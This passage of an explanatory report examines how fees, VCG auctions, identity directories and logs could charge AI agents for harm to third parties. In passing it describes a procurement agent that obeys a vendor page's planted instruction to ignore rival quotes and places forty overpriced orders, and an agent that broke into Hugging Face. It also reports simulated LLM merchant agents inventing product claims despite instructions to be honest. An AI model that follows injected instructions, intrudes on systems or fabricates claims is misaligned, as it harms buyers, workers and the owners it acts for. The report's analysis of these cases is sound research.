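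The revenue is also less than the harm. At nine units, the fee brings in $1.80 while consumers bear a cost of $4.61, because the fee per unit equals the harm from the last unit and the earlier units did more harm.

Zhang and Zhang conclude that a flat licence fee is not optimal. Such a fee gives a producer no reason to publish less once it has paid. To charge by volume, an operator would have to detect AI-generated content, count it and estimate *b* and *h*. Zhang and Zhang did not measure *b*. They set it to 2 in their main simulation so that welfare would rise and then fall as AI content grew.

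Their formula charges the same fee for all AI content, whether it is an accurate translation of a product page or a fake review. It charges nothing for a fake review written by a person. As an alternative, they suggest a secure label for human-made work, which would help consumers find such work without anyone having to estimate harm, though it would not show whether the work was good.

### When the operator doesn't know the harm

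All of these fees depend on the harm of an additional unit, which the operator may not know. Faivre and Cen accept that this harm is often hard to estimate, and that a poor proxy can lead to charging too little or too much. They reply that governments can deliberately set the rate low and still collect revenue. In the query example, an operator that knows only that the harm is at least $1 can charge $1, which still raises the total from $13.50 to $16 if the true harm is $3.

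The operator can also adjust the fee as it learns. Suppose that when traffic is *q* thousand queries, another thousand would cause *q*/2 dollars of harm. The operator can measure the delay but doesn't know what the queries are worth. At nine thousand queries, it finds a harm of $4.50 and charges that amount per thousand. Traffic falls to 4,500 queries, where the harm is $2.25, so the operator lowers the fee to match and traffic rises to 6,750. After a few more rounds, the fee settles at $3 and traffic at six thousand queries, which is the best outcome.

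*From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) examines tolls that follow current traffic in a model with different kinds of users. The planner must be able to observe what those users are doing, and even then the system can settle at a stable point that is not the best one.

The volume-based fee can produce the same trap. With *b* at 2 and *h* at 1, suppose another unit of AI content is worth 1.1 − 0.1*D* dollars before counting the noise. On an empty platform the fee is $2 and the first unit is worth about $1.10, so nobody publishes anything. At nine units, the fee and the value of another unit would both be 20 cents, and total value net of the noise would be $1.24 higher than on the empty platform. An operator that always charges for the current harm never gets from zero to nine units. It would have to start with a lower fee, which requires some idea of the volume it is aiming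 for.

### When agents can go elsewhere

Agents can also avoid a fee by leaving. Suppose they can use a rival service for an extra $1 per thousand queries, and queries there do the same $3 of harm per thousand. If the first service charges a $3 fee, the agents all move and make eight thousand queries on the rival. The total is then $8, compared with $13.50 if the first service charged nothing. The first service can charge at most about $1 without losing them.

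Faivre and Cen see the same danger in national taxes. A tax on electricity or water may lead AI companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction or move their computing abroad.

Agents can avoid a fee by moving elsewhere, and how much this matters depends on where the harm occurs. If an agent takes its near-copies to another database, the first operator has at least protected its own users from the clutter. But the factory workers gain nothing if the manufacturer orders the same machine guards through a different marketplace. To protect them, either a law has to impose the fee on every marketplace, or someone has to collect it at a point the buyer and seller can't bypass, such as a payment network that all the marketplaces use.

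An operator could instead use the revenue to persuade principals to stay. With the $3 fee, principals gain $18 a day if they stay and $32 if they leave. A fixed rebate of $14 a day would make up the difference, as long as they couldn't collect it while sending their queries elsewhere. But that would leave only $4 of the revenue for the people who bear $18 of harm.

### When small users pay most

A fee per query can take a larger share of a small business's profit than a large one's, even though each pays only for what it uses. A corner shop may need as many queries as a supermarket chain. If each checks two thousand prices a day, each pays $6. That is 6 per cent of daily profit for a shop that makes $100 and 0.06 per cent for a chain that makes $10,000.

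The operator could exempt the first two thousand queries, but Faivre and Cen note that a threshold gives firms a reason to restructure or stay just below it, and opening a hundred accounts is much easier than splitting up a company. If most of the harm comes from thousands of small accounts, an exemption would also remove most of the fee's effect.

An equal rebate preserves the incentive better. Suppose the shop makes two thousand queries and pays $6, while a larger firm makes ten thousand and pays $30. If the operator returns $18 to each, the shop gains $12 overall and the larger firm loses $12, but both still pay $3 for every additional thousand queries. The operator still has to stop people from claiming several rebates, and it can't also give this money to the people harmed.

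Faivre and Cen argue that taxes can be easier for small firms to comply with than other AI rules, because every business already keeps accounts and files returns, while specialised rules may require new staff or consultants. A marketplace could add the fee to the bill. The corner shop may also be one of the users waiting for the price service to respond, in which case faster answers would offset part of the fee.

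## Can an auction charge bidders for harm to people who do not bid?

An operator that knows how much harm an action causes may still not know which agents should go ahead, because only the principals know what the action is worth to them. An auction collects those values as bids. If it charges each bidder for the loss that bidder causes to everyone else, nobody gains by lying about their own value. The charge can also cover harm to a neighbour who never bids, provided somebody supplies a figure for the harm.

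### Why honest bidding pays

In the simplest version, the highest bidder wins a single item and pays the second-highest bid. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7. If the agent bids honestly, it wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 12 has the same result, and bidding 5 loses the item. An agent that values the item at 5 loses the auction if it bids honestly. If it bids 8, it wins, pays 7 and ends up 2 worse off. An agent's bid therefore affects whether it wins, but not the price it pays if it does.

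The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule extends this idea to any number of items. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) describes it in three steps. Each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it. The operator picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total for the others. In a two-item example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, one bidder's presence reduces the others' total from 9 to 6, so that bidder pays 3.

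Economists call the payment an externality, but it covers only effects on the other agents that submitted reports. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a VCG message format for Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Under this format, the auctioneer charges the winner for its effect on the other bidders, but not for its effect on a household beside the road.

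### Adding a term for the harm

Suppose an operator auctions a single-vehicle delivery slot on a residential street. Carrier A would send a diesel truck, values the slot at $10 and would do $6 of harm to a neighbour. Carrier B would send an electric van, values the slot at $7 and would do $1 of harm. Under the plain VCG rule, A wins and pays $7, the value that B loses. Total welfare is then $10 − $6 = $4, whereas giving the slot to B would produce $7 − $1 = $6.

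Let *H*(*x*) be the operator's estimate of the harm from outcome *x*. The operator chooses the outcome with the highest total of reported values minus *H*(*x*). The result is 10 − 6 = 4 for A and 7 − 1 = 6 for B, so B wins. Without B, A would have won, and A and the neighbour together would have been $4 better off than with an empty slot. With B in the auction, they are $1 worse off than with an empty slot. B pays the difference, 4 + 1 = $5.

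Honesty is still the best policy. For any one bidder, let *v*(*x*) be what outcome *x* is really worth to it and *R*(*x*) the total that the other bidders report. Let *W* be the highest *R* − *H* the operator could reach without this bidder. The bidder pays *W* − [*R*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)], which leaves it with a gain of

*v*(*x*) + *R*(*x*) − *H*(*x*) − *W*

The bidder's report has no effect on *W*. The operator picks *x* to maximise the bidder's reported value plus *R*(*x*) − *H*(*x*). If the report is honest, this choice also maximises the bidder's own gain, so the bidder cannot do better by lying. Setting *H* to zero gives the proof for the plain rule. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (2025) gives a formula in which each bidder's gain equals the amount it adds to the total. B raises the total from $4 to $6, so its gain is $2.

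The proof holds only if no bidder can influence *H*. If the operator doesn't check what carriers drive, A can claim to drive an electric van. The operator then estimates A's harm at $1, and A wins and pays $7.

The proof holds even if *H* is wrong. If the operator mistakenly puts A's harm at $3, both carriers still bid honestly, but A wins with a net value of $7 against B's $6. Bids in this kind of auction show what the slot is worth to the carriers but provide no information about the harm to the neighbour.

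For a single slot, the rule is equivalent to charging a Pigouvian fee and then running an ordinary second-price auction. Of the $5 B pays, $1 is for the harm it causes and $4 is for keeping A out. The auction has more advantage over a fee when harms interact, because it compares whole outcomes. In the earlier example of AI-generated content, a fee that tracked the current harm kept the platform empty, whereas an auction with a harm term would choose the best volume directly.

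Like the fee, though, it might not raise enough to compensate readers. In the street example, B's $5 is enough to compensate the neighbour. The operator can give the neighbour $1 and keep $4 without changing anyone's incentives, because the neighbour has no say in the amount.

### Asking the neighbour

An operator that can't estimate the harm could treat the neighbour as another bidder, with a value of −$6 if A wins and −$1 if B wins. B still wins and pays $5. The usual VCG payment rule, named after Edward Clarke, also charges the neighbour. Without the neighbour's report, A would have won and the carriers' total value would have been $10 instead of $7, so the neighbour pays the $3 difference for protection.

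The neighbour has reason to take part, since it ends up $4 worse off instead of $6. But it has paid $3 to reduce the harm it suffers, and the operator has collected $8. The rule maximises the total but makes the neighbour pay for a quiet street.

If the same harm is split evenly among 100 households, no household pays anything, because the other households' reports would still decide the outcome in favor of B without its own. A household also cannot save money by understating its harm, whereas it could when the households had to raise a payment to the truck's owner by bargaining.

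The households do have to report their harm. If only 50 of them have agents, the operator sees $3 of harm from A and 50 cents from B. A then wins with a net value of $7 against B's $6.50, and the street gets the diesel truck. To avoid this, the operator has to add its own estimate of the harm to the 50 households without agents.

If the neighbour instead has a right to no harm, the slot stays empty unless the neighbour consents. Bergemann and colleagues allow for a similar baseline in their setting, where a retailer and a supplier fall back on their existing arrangement if either stays out. The neighbour's consent raises the carriers' total value from zero to the $7 that B gets from the slot, so the VCG rule pays the neighbour $7. B still pays $5, which leaves the operator $2 short.

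| Rule | Winner | Winner pays | Neighbour's payment | Neighbour, after harm | Operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VCG | A | $7 | none | −$6 | +$7 | $4 |
| Operator estimates harm, keeps the money | B | $5 | none | −$1 | +$5 | $6 |
| Operator estimates harm, compensates | B | $5 | receives $1 | $0 | +$4 | $6 |
| Neighbour reports, Clarke payments | B | $5 | pays $3 | −$4 | +$8 | $6 |
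| Neighbour reports, has a right to no harm | B | $5 | receives $7 | +$6 | −$2 | $6 |

With one neighbour and one slot, the deficit is the gap between the best and second-best net values, here $6 − $4 = $2. A third carrier with a net value of $5.50 would cut it to 50 cents. If B were the only carrier, it would pay $1 while the neighbour received $7, and the deficit would equal the whole $6 gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that such deals need this kind of outside subsidy. Bergemann and colleagues find more generally that VCG runs a surplus when agents compete for something and a deficit when each needs the other's cooperation.

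The deficit is far larger when there are more rights-holders. If each of the 100 households can block the slot, each one's consent is worth the $7 that B gains minus the 99 cents of harm to the other households. The rule therefore pays each household $6.01, or $601 in total, for harm that adds up to $1. B still pays only $5, so no operator would run this auction on a street with many residents.

Bergemann and colleagues would have the supplier pay a fixed activity fee on top of its VCG payment. A fixed amount doesn't affect which outcome is best, but the supplier won't take part if the fee exceeds its gain. In the street example with one neighbour, a $2 fee would close the deficit and take B's entire gain. The operator can't know B's gain in advance, and if it set the fee after seeing B's bid, B would have a reason to bid low.

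If the auction pays the neighbour whatever harm it reports, the neighbour has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose it claims $12 of harm from A and $6.90 from B. B wins, because its $7 value still exceeds the harm claimed, and the neighbour collects $6.90 for $1 of harm. If the neighbour claims $7.50 from B instead, the slot stays empty and everyone loses. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) likewise notes that rational agents reporting their costs to a planner overstate them when payments equal reports.

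An operator with a decent estimate of the harm can therefore achieve an efficient result, compensate the neighbour and have money left over. When only the neighbour knows the harm, the operator has to compromise either the neighbour's protection or its own budget.

### Auctions that already count effects on others

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, study a sale in which one buyer's purchase hurts those who didn't buy. A country may care less about owning a weapon than about keeping it from a rival. They find that the seller can collect money from countries that receive nothing. When the harm is large compared with the value of owning the weapon, the seller may earn most by charging countries to keep it from being sold to anyone. Countries pay because the weapon may otherwise go to the rival they fear most. A marketplace operator that keeps the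 revenue could collect similar payments on a smaller scale. The neighbour would pay up to $5 to get the van instead of the diesel truck, so the operator would profit from having the truck in the auction.

Advertising is a closer match, because the people affected don't bid. In *Ad Auction Design and User Experience*, Abrams and Schwarz describe a hidden cost of search ads that annoy or mislead people, which is that they lead people to ignore later ads. They propose that the auction charge advertisers for this cost. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 a click with a hidden cost of $1.50, and another bids $1 with a hidden cost of 20 cents. After subtracting the hidden cost, the first bid is worth 50 cents a click and the second is worth 80 cents, so the lower bid should win.

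Meta's ad auction works on a similar principle. It ranks ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the viewer does what the advertiser wants, plus a term for the ad's value to the user. Meta now calls this term ad quality and bases it partly on how often people hide the ad and on features such as sensational wording. An ad that people dislike therefore needs a higher bid to win.

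These auctions show that a large platform can estimate an effect on people who don't bid and include it in the ranking. But those people are the platform's own users. It loses money when they leave or stop clicking, and it has a record of their clicks. An operator has no such incentive or data for the factory workers who use the machine guards, or for someone harmed by an advertised product that a friend bought, so it has much less reason to include them in *H* and would find the harm to them much harder to estimate.

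### Does the rule break down when preferences depend on the prompt?

The same language model may rank two outcomes differently under different instructions. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that VCG therefore fails for LLM agents. Guo's theorem is that for any payment scheme, some set of prompts makes honest reporting a bad choice for at least one agent.

The proof doesn't establish this, because it reverses the sign of the payment. Guo sets an agent's payment equal to the others' total with the agent present minus their total without it, whereas VCG subtracts in the opposite order. In the plain street auction, Guo's formula would pay A $7 for winning instead of charging it $7. A carrier with no use for the slot would gain by bidding high, whatever its prompt.

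The profitable lie in the proof disappears once the sign is corrected. When the agent is honest, the operator chooses the outcome with the highest total, which includes the agent's own value. The agent's gain is that total minus a constant, so a lie that changes the outcome can't increase it. The proof also keeps the agent's prompt fixed while the agent considers lying, so if the argument worked, it would refute VCG for people too.

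A problem can arise before the payments, when an agent gets its owner's valuation wrong. Suppose B's owner values the slot at $7, but a prompt that stresses thrift leads B's agent to value it at $4. The agent honestly reports $4, so B's net value falls to $3, A wins, and the neighbour gets the truck. The auction has worked correctly with the wrong valuation, and no payment rule can detect the error. The owner could prevent it by approving a figure before the auction and requiring the agent to use it.

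Guo recommends mechanisms that are obviously strategy-proof, meaning that at every step the worst result of playing honestly is at least as good as the best result of deviating. These can help an agent that reasons badly, but they don't help B's owner, because an agent that thinks the slot is worth $4 will turn down a price of $5 however simple the question. Guo's estimates suggest the problem is fairly small. For the four models in the thesis, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, reasoning errors contribute 11 to 19 percentage points to the rate of departures from honest play, and prompt-driven reversals contribute 1.5 to 3.

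### How honestly do LLM agents bid?

Agents may not bid honestly if they misunderstand a rule that rewards honesty. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in a sealed-bid VCG auction for a single item. Three agents with assigned values, such as 40, 65 and 90, bid against each other, and each model played 30 auctions.

Llama-4-scout bid 90 for the highest-value bidder in all 30 auctions. Llama-3.1-8b-instant did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. With both models, the item still went to the right bidder every time because the runner-up's value was much lower, so an operator that checked only who won would have missed the difference. The test covers two models from one hosting service. In a first run, Llama-4-scout's bids looked less honest than they were because the software that read its replies sometimes mistook an earlier number for the bid.

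Other studies cover more models in auctions where VCG and the second-price rule are the same. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures the average size of the bidding error as a share of the average honest bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) reports the average amount by which bids fell below or above value, for values from $0 to $49. It also includes an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises step by step and each agent only has to say whether it stays in.

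| Bidder | Average size of error, sealed bids (Shah and colleagues) | Average bid minus value, sealed bids (Zhu and colleagues) | Same, ascending clock (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| People (reconstructed from published experiments) | 5.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
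| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku looks accurate in one column and poor in another, largely because it sometimes bids too high and sometimes too low, and these errors cancel in the average. Most of the models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose weaker models, since a model that already bids honestly has no room to improve. More capable models in a further test were already close to honest bidding. Misunderstanding the auction is therefore mainly a risk with small or old models, though these are also the cheapest to run.

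The typical mistake is to bid as if the winner paid its own bid. GPT-4o bid 82 to 88 per cent of its value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Unlike the thrifty prompt given to B's agent, some instructions change the bid without changing the assigned value. Telling the weaker models to be risk-averse raised their average error from $3.20 to $4.71, while setting out the possible payoffs cut it to $1.29.

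With a harm term, bidding errors can hurt people outside the auction. On the street, B loses if it bids more than $2 too low, and the neighbour then suffers $6 of harm instead of $1. Smaller errors can also make A win if they coincide, for example if A bids 11 per cent too high and B bids 17 per cent too low, the largest proportional errors that Llama-3.1-8b-instant made. If every agent bids low by the same proportion, harm counts for too much. A carrier that values the slot at $7 and does $6.50 of harm would bid $6.16 if it bid 12 per cent below its value. That is less than the harm, so the slot would stay empty even though using it would bring a net benefit of 50 cents.

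The ascending clock can also account for harm if the operator adds each carrier's estimated harm to the clock price. A then starts at $6 and B at $1. When the clock has risen by $4, A faces a price of $10 and drops out. B wins at $5, as before, and neither agent has to reason about anyone else's bid. This works well for one slot, but carriers that need several slots together would need a more complicated procedure.

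### False names, collusion and repeated sales

The proof assumes that each bidder submits one report. Suppose two slots are for sale. One carrier values the pair at $12, another values it at $10, and neither wants a single slot. The second carrier should lose, but it can open two accounts and bid $11 for one slot from each. Both accounts win, and each pays $1, the difference between the first carrier's $12 bid and the other account's $11 bid. The second carrier gets slots worth $10 for $2, and the total value falls from $12 to $10.

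People who report harm can also gain by using more than one name. The neighbour in the first example pays $3 for protection under Clarke payments. If it reports the same harm under two names, the operator counts $12 of harm from A and $2 from B. B wins, and would still win if either name withdrew, so neither name pays. Duplicate reports could also block A when A should have the slot. This would happen if A's true harm were only $2 but two names each claimed $6, and again neither name would pay. To run the auction safely, the operator must be able to verify the identities of both the bidders and the people who report harm.

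Two real households that coordinate can do the same without breaking any identity rule. B could also pay the neighbour to report $10 of harm from A instead of $6. The higher report cuts B's payment from $5 to $1 and leaves the neighbour's payment at $3, so the two have $4 to share.

Collusion among the carriers is less dangerous to the neighbour when the operator supplies *H*. If A agrees to stay out, B pays $1 instead of $5 and the operator loses $4, but B still pays for the harm it does. Even a cartel of all the bidders would choose the van, because together they would gain $6 from sending it and only $4 from sending the diesel truck and paying for its harm.

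Honest bidding can also stop being the best strategy when sales follow one another. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) studies LLM agents that buy and sell the right to work on successive steps of a task. Its argument for honest bids assumes that agents care only about the current transaction. Suppose a carrier needs one slot, worth $10 to it on either of two days, and faces a rival bid of $7 today and none tomorrow. If it bids honestly today, it pays $7 and gains $3. If it waits and wins tomorrow, it pays nothing and gains $10. The operator could remove the incentive to wait by selling both days in one auction, but an agent marketplace that runs all day can't wait for every future bidder.

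### The work of computing the payments

To find one agent's payment, the operator has to solve the whole allocation problem again without that agent. In an ordinary auction it can skip the losers, who pay nothing, so with 40 winners it solves 41 problems, one with every agent and one without each winner. Each problem is trivial with a single slot, but 20 slots can form about a million different bundles, and a carrier may have a separate value for each. Including harm means more work unless the total is the sum of the harm each truck causes alone. If two trucks at once cause a traffic jam that neither would cause alone, the operator needs a harm estimate for every combination it considers.

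Approximate answers are quicker to compute, but they can weaken agents' incentive to report honestly. The proof relies on the operator finding the outcome with the highest total. If the software sometimes misses it, an agent may gain from a false report that steers the software to a better outcome.

Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, show that estimates can work in at least one setting, where several teams share a server and no money changes hands. For each pair of teams, the system keeps an account of how much one team's requests have reduced the other's expected use of the server. A team that runs up too large a debt has to stop requesting time for a while. Calculating these effects exactly would require tracing each request's consequences through every later period. Lin and colleagues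 instead estimate the effects by simulating two futures, one with the team's actual request and one with a typical honest request, and stopping once the two coincide.

The computation needed in each period grows with the square of the number of teams, but on average it does not grow with the length of the schedule. A team that follows a simple prescribed strategy can get nearly the largest share of its ideal use that any scheduler could guarantee every team, even if all the others collude against it. However, only teams with jobs to run have accounts. To protect someone who never uses the server, such as a resident disturbed by its cooling fans, the operator would have to open an account for that person and make its own estimate of the harm.

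## What would agents have to disclose, and who could then be charged?

To bill someone for harm, an operator has to know whose agent acted, what it did and how that affected other people. A marketplace could require agents to disclose all three, but different people need different parts of this information. For example, a worker hurt by a faulty machine guard needs to know which company ordered the guard, but not how its price was negotiated.

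| Disclosure | Who needs it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind the agent | Operator and regulator; the counterparty if a deal goes wrong | Billing a fee, catching a bidder with two names, suing for damage |
| What the agent did | Operator and regulator; an affected person needs the part that concerns her | Fees per query or message, enforcing contracts, liability after an accident |
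| How the action is likely to affect others | Operator and the people affected | Bargaining over harm, the harm term in an auction |

### Tying an agent to an owner

Tomašev and colleagues would admit an agent to the market only after someone has verified its owner's legal identity. The agent gets a cryptographic identifier, such as a public key, and a central directory links it to the owner. The agent signs its messages with a matching private key, so anyone can check where they came from. If the agent creates other agents, the same owner is responsible for them. A counterparty doesn't need to see the owner's name, as long as the operator will reveal it in a dispute.

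With such a directory, an operator could count all of one owner's accounts together. A carrier could no longer bid for two delivery slots under two names, and a firm could no longer stay below a fee threshold by opening a hundred accounts. But one person can register several companies, so the operator would also have to find out who controls each company. The directory also doesn't cover the neighbours who report harm. To check that each report comes from a different household, the operator would have to ask people who never joined the marketplace to prove who they are.

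### Keeping a record

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents' decisions and transactions recorded in a log that nobody can edit undetected. Each entry contains a short fingerprint, called a hash, computed from the entry before it. If an owner alters the twelfth entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the thirteenth. This exposes later tampering, but not an entry that was false from the start, such as one in which a carrier records its diesel truck as an electric van.

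Darapaneni and colleagues propose recording more than an agent's payments, which wouldn't explain why it placed a harmful order. Their record would run from the source data through the agent's inferences and decision to the action and its effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. They consider this record necessary for any liability rule, because nobody can assign shares of a harm to causes they can't trace.

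### Tracing an agent from outside

Agents can also do harm on websites that have no directory. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack but had no standard way to tell whose agent it was. It found out only when its investigation connected with OpenAI's own, according to Chocron and colleagues.

They propose that an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, trace such agents by putting a marker where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference code in a support message. If the agent runs on a model hosted by an AI company, the code ends up in that company's logs. The authority sends the company the code and the time, and the company searches the sessions active then for the matching account. In tests, the search found every code that reached the model, although ordinary processing, such as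 summarising a web page, sometimes removed a code before the model saw it.

Some owners might strip out such codes, so the marker can instead be a combination of ordinary features, such as a topic and a tone of voice. With five features planted and any three enough for a match, the search found 96.4 per cent of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 per cent of unmarked ones. For web pages, with any four of the five required, it found 96.9 per cent of marked pages and wrongly matched 10.6 per cent of unmarked ones.

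If 10,000 conversations were active in the search window, a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter test, which required six of nine features, would cut that to about 20, but it found only 79 per cent of marked conversations. The method therefore produces a list of suspects for a person to review, as Chocron and colleagues intend, and not a basis for automatic billing. The tests used synthetic conversations, and a determined owner can weaken the method if they accept somewhat worse performance from the agent. The method also can't trace an agent whose model runs on its owner's computers instead of an AI company's.

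### Forty orders and five causes

Finding the account doesn't settle who was at fault. In the earlier procurement case, an agent read a vendor's page that contained an instruction to ignore a rival's quotes, and then placed forty overpriced orders. Darapaneni and colleagues identify five causes: the page, the software that retrieved it, the model that followed the instruction, the authority to order without approval, and a review only once a month. Changing any one of them would have prevented most or all of the orders.

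Joint causes may be common. *AUDITA* (2026) introduced faults into systems in which one agent solves a problem and another combines the answers. Both agents shared responsibility for 138 of the 145 failures, though that count depends on how the paper defines their duties. Software is still poor at assigning responsibility. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an accuracy of 53.5 per cent for naming the responsible agent in one set of failures. On *AUDITA*'s measure of error, a language model acting as judge scored 0.589 and the paper's own method scored 0.159, but that method has an advantage because it relies on the same definition of duty as the answer key.

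Suppose the forty orders were for machine guards, and each did $100 of expected harm to workers, or $4,000 in all. The simplest division is an equal split among the five causes, or $800 each. The vendor would pay $800 for the page, the company that supplied the agent would pay $1,600 for the retrieval software and the model, and the manufacturer would pay $1,600 for the ordering authority and the monthly review. But if the investigator counted the retrieval software and the model as one cause, the supplier's bill would fall to $1,000.

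*Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) splits blame equally when training agents, but withholds half of it when some of the sources remain unresolved. If charges followed the same rule, the workers would be left $2,000 short unless a fund made up the difference.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, instead compare the probability of the harm with and without each party's contribution. They count only harm that a reasonably informed party would have foreseen, so a party can't avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. Here the vendor, the supplier and the manufacturer could each have prevented nearly all the harm, so their contributions add up to almost 300 per cent. Hu and colleagues scale the shares to add up to 100 per cent, with any remainder going to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards or monitoring. Their conditions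 don't determine how large that remainder should be, so an operator would need another rule to set it.

Dividing the bill also weakens each party's reason to take care. Suppose pages like this appear every month, the agent places two orders a day, and a daily review would cost the manufacturer $2,000 a month more than it saves in overpayments. The review would stop 38 of the 40 monthly orders and prevent $3,800 of harm, so it is worth doing. But a manufacturer that pays two-fifths of the harm would save only $1,520 in charges, so it would keep the monthly review. Charging all three parties the full $4,000 would give each the right incentive, but it would collect $12,000 for $4,000 of harm.

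The marketplace could also assign duties in advance. If its rules required buyers to review orders daily, a manufacturer that didn't could owe the full amount. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues that a software checker that nobody asked to look for an error shouldn't be blamed just because it could have caught it.

Courts don't always divide responsibility either. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) describes a case in which a disease could have come from exposure at work or from another source. The UK Supreme Court assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure because it had "materially increased the risk".

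The most practical rule for the injured workers would probably be to let them collect full compensation from the registered owner of the agent that placed the order. The operator already knows who the owner is. The owner has dealt with both the vendor and the agent's supplier, and can try to recover their shares from them. If the vendor has vanished, the manufacturer bears the loss instead of the workers.

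### Would the workers find out?

A right to compensation is of little use to people who don't know an agent was involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 46 research papers about AI agents and 17 other public documents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, and recorded which functions each clearly described.

| What the document clearly described | Documents, out of 63 |
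|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Only one document set out a clear way to challenge an action, and it was about designing AI systems in general, not about a working agent. Even when a document recognised that an agent affects outsiders, it rarely provided them with notice, standing (a recognised right to challenge the act) or an identifier to cite in a complaint.

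One person did the main coding, and no second person completed a check of it. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail. Companies may also have complaint procedures they don't publish. The counts therefore describe what the public can learn from these documents, and can't show how often real agents lack safeguards.

Shi and DiFranzo say an affected person may need to know only which action involved her, on what authority the agent acted, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. If a booking agent cancels another passenger's seat, the airline can send that passenger the reference number and contact she needs. She doesn't need the agent's full log. The operator has no address for the workers who will use a batch of machine guards, but it could require the vendor to print the order's identifier on the packaging. It could also let a union or safety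 inspector complain on the workers' behalf.

### Punishing lies without knowing the truth

Agents that must disclose expected harm have a reason to understate it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem with product listings. They used real brand catalogues to build simulated markets of 30 merchants, each an LLM agent. The agents could invent features such as waterproofing to beat their rivals. In preliminary tests under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of listings contained made-up claims, even though the agents were told to be honest.

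The platform in the study can't check the claims. It sees only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Each round, it lowers a seller's reputation by

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

where *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* is the rate the platform forgives, and *c* and *λ* set the severity. With *τ* at about 7.5 per cent, an honest seller with a complaint rate of 5 per cent loses nothing. With *λ* at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with a reputation of zero. The reason for this is that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each lie brings fewer complaints.

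Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty and 96 per cent under three standard reputation rules. Buyers gained because sellers with low ratings sold less.

But the penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They became more honest only when, after their rating fell, software also added a note to their instructions saying that their last change had hurt sales and that they should reverse it. When the note stayed in place, the share of added claims that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A real platform could send sellers such a note, but it couldn't make their agents follow it.

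### Complaints from people who never bought anything

The method fails when complaints about lies are too rare to distinguish from mistaken complaints. Under Yang and colleagues' formula, if 30 per cent of misled buyers complain, a careful liar can lie in 10 per cent of its claims without penalty. If 10 per cent complain, it can lie in half of its claims, and if 7.5 per cent or fewer complain, it can lie in all of them.

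Suppose a vendor falsely states that its machine guards add no risk, and one batch in a thousand injures a worker. Even if every injured worker complained, the complaint rate would be 0.1 per cent, too low for the vendor to lose any reputation. Complaints may work better for delivery noise, because dozens of households may hear the same truck and could report the number on its side. But households have no purchase record to show that a complaint is real, and a rival carrier could submit a hundred fake ones. The false complaints in the simulation were honest mistakes, and Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work.

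An operator would often do better to ask for facts it can check, such as the vehicle's registration number or the guard's safety certificate, and make its own estimate of the harm. In the street auction, the carrier with the diesel truck gained $3 by passing it off as an electric van. If the operator inspected one delivery in twenty, any penalty above $60 would make that lie unprofitable. The operator could take the penalty from a deposit.

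### Privacy, trade secrets and unread disclosures

The log of a shopping agent can reveal that its user is pregnant or ill. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose such data to developers and auditors who don't need it. They recommend time limits on storage and a separate view of the same record for each audience. The owner could also keep the full record and give the operator only its fingerprint, which would later prove that nobody had changed it. A missing record should then count against the owner, because otherwise owners will tend to delete embarrassing ones.

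Companies will object that logs reveal their suppliers, costs and highest acceptable prices. This is a good reason to show those details only to a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy. The risk of higher prices would also be a reason for confidentiality, even if companies didn't mind publishing the details. Tomašev and colleagues note that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market, and a public record of every deal would give them more data to learn from.

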